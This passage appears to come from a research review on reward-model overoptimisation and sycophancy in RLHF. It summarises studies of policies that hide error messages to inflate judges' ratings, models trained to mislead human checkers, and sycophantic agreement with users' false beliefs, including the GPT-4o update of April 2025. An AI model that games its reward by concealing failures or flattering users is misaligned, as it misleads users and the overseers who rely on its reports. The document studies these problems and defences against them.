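Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text with unusually high scores, but the best they found was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring but limited, because the study covered only two models and measured the tails of the scores rather than the errors. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that real errors are independent of true value.

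### When the labels get worse

In the experiments with gold models, the labels stay equally reliable however much the policy changes, but human labelers may become less reliable as responses become harder to judge.

One reason judges make systematic errors is that they see only part of what a model did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) describes an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from its user. Suppose a successful installation is worth 1 and a failed one 0, and the judge believes that a log without errors means success four times in five. The judge then values a hidden failure at 0.8 and, under the Bradley-Terry model, prefers it to an openly reported failure 69% of the time. More labels from this judge would show the same preference.

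Lang and colleagues proved that if training maximises how good the visible record looks and the resulting policy is not truly the best one, the policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. In deceptive inflation, the policy makes judges overestimate its results more than the best policy would. In overjustification, it gives up some true reward to stop judges underestimating its results, for example by filling the output with needlessly detailed logs. If developers know what judges believe about the parts they can't see, they can sometimes correct for those beliefs, but in other cases the comparisons can't identify the true reward.

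Judges who see the whole answer can also accept a convincing mistake. The best-known evidence is from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models on questions about long stories and on programming problems, then paid people to check the answers within three minutes for a story and ten for a program. After the models were trained, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their answers, although the answers were hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 points on the stories and 18 on the programs.

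However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code. The reward model's input left out the story, and the policy's input included so little of it that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. They reran one of the story experiments with a newer model and the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and no longer fell as the learned score rose. When they truncated the stories again with the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but still didn't fall as the score rose. They didn't repeat the tests on people, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. But the original figures are poor evidence of how large the effect is in ordinary preference training.

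The share of labels that are right can fall even if the judges don't change. Suppose judges are right on 90% of pairs that differ in a visible flaw and 40% of pairs that differ in a hidden one. If nine tenths of the pairs differ in a visible flaw and the rest in a hidden one, 85% of labels are right. Training removes the visible flaws first. Once only a fifth of the pairs differ in a visible flaw, half of the labels are right, and further training would favour hidden flaws.

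### Evidence for the defences

The most direct way to correct a reward model's errors on unfamiliar responses is to collect new labels on the policy's current outputs. Gao and colleagues predicted from the curve above that splitting reinforcement learning into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, would add $b\,d\log k$ to true quality. Each added round would therefore help less than the one before.

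Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF on a small language model, with a gold model as the judge. After one round, true quality fell below zero on the gold model's scale once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds it stayed positive, although most of the improvement came in the first three. Combining the labels from every round and restarting each round from the original policy worked best. Policies that continued from an over-optimised one often failed to recover. This is good evidence that fresh labels can correct a reward model's mistakes on new outputs. But hidden failures can't mislead the gold model, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the judges' mistakes enter the next round.

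A second defence is to train several reward models and combine their scores, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes. Using the lowest score guards against a response that only one model overrates. As with panels of judges, this doesn't help when all the models have learned the same mistake from the same labels. In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, averaging the reward models from successive rounds was not significantly better than using the latest one. With larger reward models, both averaging and taking the lowest score did nearly as well as combining all the labels.

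Developers can also stop early. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty affected true quality in the same way as stopping sooner and did not improve quality at a given KL divergence, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* derives a stopping rule that guarantees a limit on regret. For best-of-n, Gui and colleagues used half their data to choose a maximum $n$ and the other half to test it. The cap raised accuracy by 9 percentage points in the six combinations with unreliable top scores, but by less than 1 point on average across all 65. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) instead adjusts the selection rule for each prompt, making it more cautious when the scores have heavy tails, and reports better results than fixed rules on mathematics and human preferences.

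Gui and colleagues had automatic correctness checks to help them choose their cap. Developers who rely instead on judges' approval could stop too late if the judges miss hidden failures.

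## Sycophancy as a consistent error in human comparisons

Judges can favour a worse response even when they can see everything in it. The best-studied case is sycophancy, which here means endorsing a user's false belief. Suppose a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and adds that the answer is probably yes. A sycophantic response agrees, while a corrective one explains that muscle can't turn into fat. (Many researchers also use the word for flattery and excessive emotional support.)

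Judges who reward agreement favour whichever side of a question the user is on. If half of users believe a claim and half reject it, these judges will favour the claim in half of their labels and oppose it in the rest. The errors would cancel if the reward model's only input were the responses. But its input also includes the prompt, so it can learn to reward responses that match what the user seems to believe.

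### What raters prefer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in 15,000 pairs of responses from a public dataset of human comparisons. GPT-4 described how the responses in each pair differed on 23 features, and a statistical model used those features to predict which response people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

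Sharma and his co-authors then tested the reward model used to train Claude 2, an early Anthropic chatbot, on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually outscored the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers, who had not written the prompts and could not look anything up, also mostly preferred the explained corrections, though less reliably on harder misconceptions. The researchers had chosen each sycophantic answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, so these results show how well optimised falsehoods can do and don't estimate how often ordinary labels are wrong.

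The preference looks weaker in ordinary data. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF (the dataset Sharma used), 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment. It was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that labels that reward agreement for good reasons could still teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general.

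### When training makes a behaviour more common

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a reward model turns such a preference into behaviour. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if response $y$ shows some behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Under KL-regularised training, which gives each response the weight $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the behaviour's new frequency is $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g\,e^{r/\beta}]/\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^{r/\beta}]$. Subtracting its old frequency gives

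$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(g,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

Because the denominator is always positive, training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour covaries positively with the weight under the reference policy. The same result holds for best-of-n with the weight $u^{n-1}$, where $u$ is the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than $y$.

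For sycophancy, suppose a share $p$ of the reference policy's responses agree with the user's false belief. If the average weight is $m_1$ for these responses and $m_0$ for the others, the change in the frequency of agreement is

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

Agreement increases if $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$. If the reference policy almost never endorses the falsehood, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero and the change is small, unless the weights differ enormously.

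When optimisation is weak, $\beta$ is large and $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1+r/\beta$. The change is then roughly $p(1-p)(\bar r_a-\bar r_c)/\beta$, where $\bar r_a$ and $\bar r_c$ are the mean rewards of agreeing and correcting responses. Its direction therefore depends only on which mean is higher.

### Winning most comparisons but losing on average

Shapira and his co-authors traced this difference in means back to the labels. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the judges' choices, the difference in means is the average log-odds over mixed pairs, which set an agreeing response $y_1$ against a correcting response $y_0$:

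$$B = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0)}{P(y_0\succ y_1)}\right]$$

If the Bradley-Terry model fits badly, $B$ and the difference in means can have opposite signs, but a large enough $B$ still guarantees that agreement has the higher mean reward.

Because $B$ is an average of log-odds, agreement can win most mixed pairs and still have the lower mean reward. For example, suppose half of the reference policy's responses correct the user and half agree. Nine tenths of the agreeing responses are mild, and judges prefer them to a correction 58% of the time. The other tenth endorse something dangerous, and judges prefer them only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 52% of mixed pairs, but the log-odds are +0.32 for the mild responses and −4.60 for the dangerous ones, so

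$$B = 0.9\times 0.32+0.1\times(-4.60) = -0.17$$

Weak optimisation therefore makes agreement less common. If judges preferred the dangerous responses 10% of the time instead of 1%, $B$ would be +0.07 and agreement would become more common. The majority's choice on each pair is the same in both cases, so only the strength of its preferences determines which way the policy moves.

Stronger optimisation can reverse the result again. The table shows the trained policy in the original example, where $B$ is −0.17.

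| $\beta$ | Mild agreement | Dangerous agreement | All agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| 10 | 46.6% | 3.2% | 49.8% |
| 5 | 48.0% | 2.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 55.4% | under 0.1% | 55.4% |
| 0.2 | 81.9% | under 0.1% | 81.9% |

Judges score dangerous agreement very low, so training nearly eliminates it. After that, those low scores no longer matter, and mild agreement still scores higher than correction. A developer who looked only at the mean rewards would expect sycophancy to fall, but at $\beta=1$ it rises by five points.

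### Measuring the tilt in real reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions from a test set that Sharma's group had built. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer, and in others the user challenges the model's answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored all the responses.

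The agreeing responses had the higher mean score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no better in this respect. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an answer than when the user suggested one.

Some of this tilt may reflect style, since instructions to support the user could also produce a warmer or more confident tone, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. At least one prompt, which asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue, contained no false belief.

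The next experiment tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour. The researchers divided the prompts by whether agreement or correction had the higher mean score, then used best-of-$n$ to select among responses from a different language model. As $n$ grew, the selected response was sycophantic more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on prompts where correction had.

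This is good evidence that the tilt carries over from one model's responses to another's. It tests the theory as a whole less stringently, because the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the responses. Shapira and colleagues also compared a model before and after reinforcement learning and found more sycophancy afterwards, but one comparison can't establish that the training caused the increase.

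### A penalty for agreement

The same analysis suggests a correction. Developers could subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward whenever a response endorses a false belief. For a single prompt, the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\;\beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the example with $\beta=1$, this penalty is 0.22, and it brings agreement back from 55% to 50%. Shapira and colleagues proved that, of all policies that don't increase agreement, the policy with this penalty has the smallest KL divergence from the one ordinary training would have produced. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so they also derived a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. It prevents an increase on average, but not on every prompt.

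The penalty only prevents sycophancy from rising, so a model that was sycophantic before preference training would remain so. Developers also need a reliable detector of agreement and have to know which prompts contain false beliefs. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and a response can endorse one through what it emphasises. If the detector misses some kinds of endorsement, training can make those kinds more common, as it does with exploitable errors in automatic checkers.

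Shapira and his co-authors did not test their penalty. They cite earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n. It remains unclear how much of the benefit of preference training would remain under such a penalty.

### Users who label their own prompts

Raters may favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are a major cause, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but have not tested, that labels from users produce more sycophantic reward models and policies than labels from independent raters.

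The data from Bhattacharjee and colleagues fit the conjecture in one respect. On false moral or interpersonal claims, the margin for agreement was 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on responses to their own prompts. It was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators across five countries to capture diverse values. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and instructions. Across all claims, the margin was larger in HH-RLHF, where crowd workers acted as users, than in Chatbot Arena. A proper test would have users and independent raters label the same responses.

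### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o shows how approval from users can affect a deployed model. OpenAI began releasing the update in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI found it was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

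According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

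OpenAI released the model after its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. OpenAI gave these positive results more weight than the testers' doubts, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied on users' approval, as the new reward signal did, so it was likely to share that signal's errors.

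OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. Its explanation is credible, but the company called it an early assessment and did not report how much each change contributed, so the case doesn't prove that the thumbs-up signal was the main cause.

More recent experiments support the concern about using approval as a check. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, created several versions of GPT-5.4-mini by varying its instructions, then randomly assigned about 400 people to use one version to discuss policy or get feedback on their writing. On a separate test in which a simulated user kept challenging the model's answers, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for a version told to agree with the user. Participants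 nonetheless rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They didn't rate the more sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one.

### Measurements in 2026

Current models vary widely in sycophancy. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures how far a model's expressed belief in a claim moves when the user's apparent belief changes, both in log-odds. A score of 20 means the model moves about a fifth as far as the user. Among leading models in August 2026, scores in conversation ranged from 1 (indistinguishable from zero) for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 7 and Gemini 3.7 Flash at 16.

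Scores were much higher, from 17 to 70, when the user assigned a task that assumed a doubtful claim was true. Botas and colleagues counted only tasks where accuracy clearly mattered, such as a doctor asking for a report that justifies discharging a patient. A model can therefore resist a false belief in conversation but still act on it when given a task.

Replacing human judges with AI doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI model write grading criteria for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. Their prompt never mentioned sycophancy, but the criteria for social harmony rewarded responses that avoided correcting users who were wrong. They then trained a small Llama model with an AI judge that either emphasised or suppressed each value. Inappropriate agreement was 0.3 percentage points higher with the values emphasised than suppressed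 after 10 training steps, and 3 points higher after 1,000. By then, the difference was positive for all 20 values. The researchers had chosen these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Emphasising randomly chosen values sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it.

Preference training may also be a smaller cause of sycophancy than the GPT-4o case suggests. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models at each stage of training on three benchmarks. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. This is consistent with the covariance result, which implies that training reduces sycophancy when corrections have the higher average weight.

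The size of the effect also depends on the test. For OLMo 3 7B, Yang and colleagues found that preference training raised the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers from 60.5% to 63.8%, but Blank and colleagues had found a much larger increase on a different measure. Some tests also count justified changes as sycophancy. In *FIGS* (2026), 9 of 40 responses flagged under SycEval, one of the benchmarks in Yang's study, were valid corrections.

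Yang's study also does not rule out human preferences as a cause of sycophancy. In all three model families, the chosen responses in the preference data were on average more sycophantic than the rejected ones, judging by the models' internal activity. Much of the earlier training data also came from other companies' models, which had already gone through preference training and may have passed on what they learned from it.
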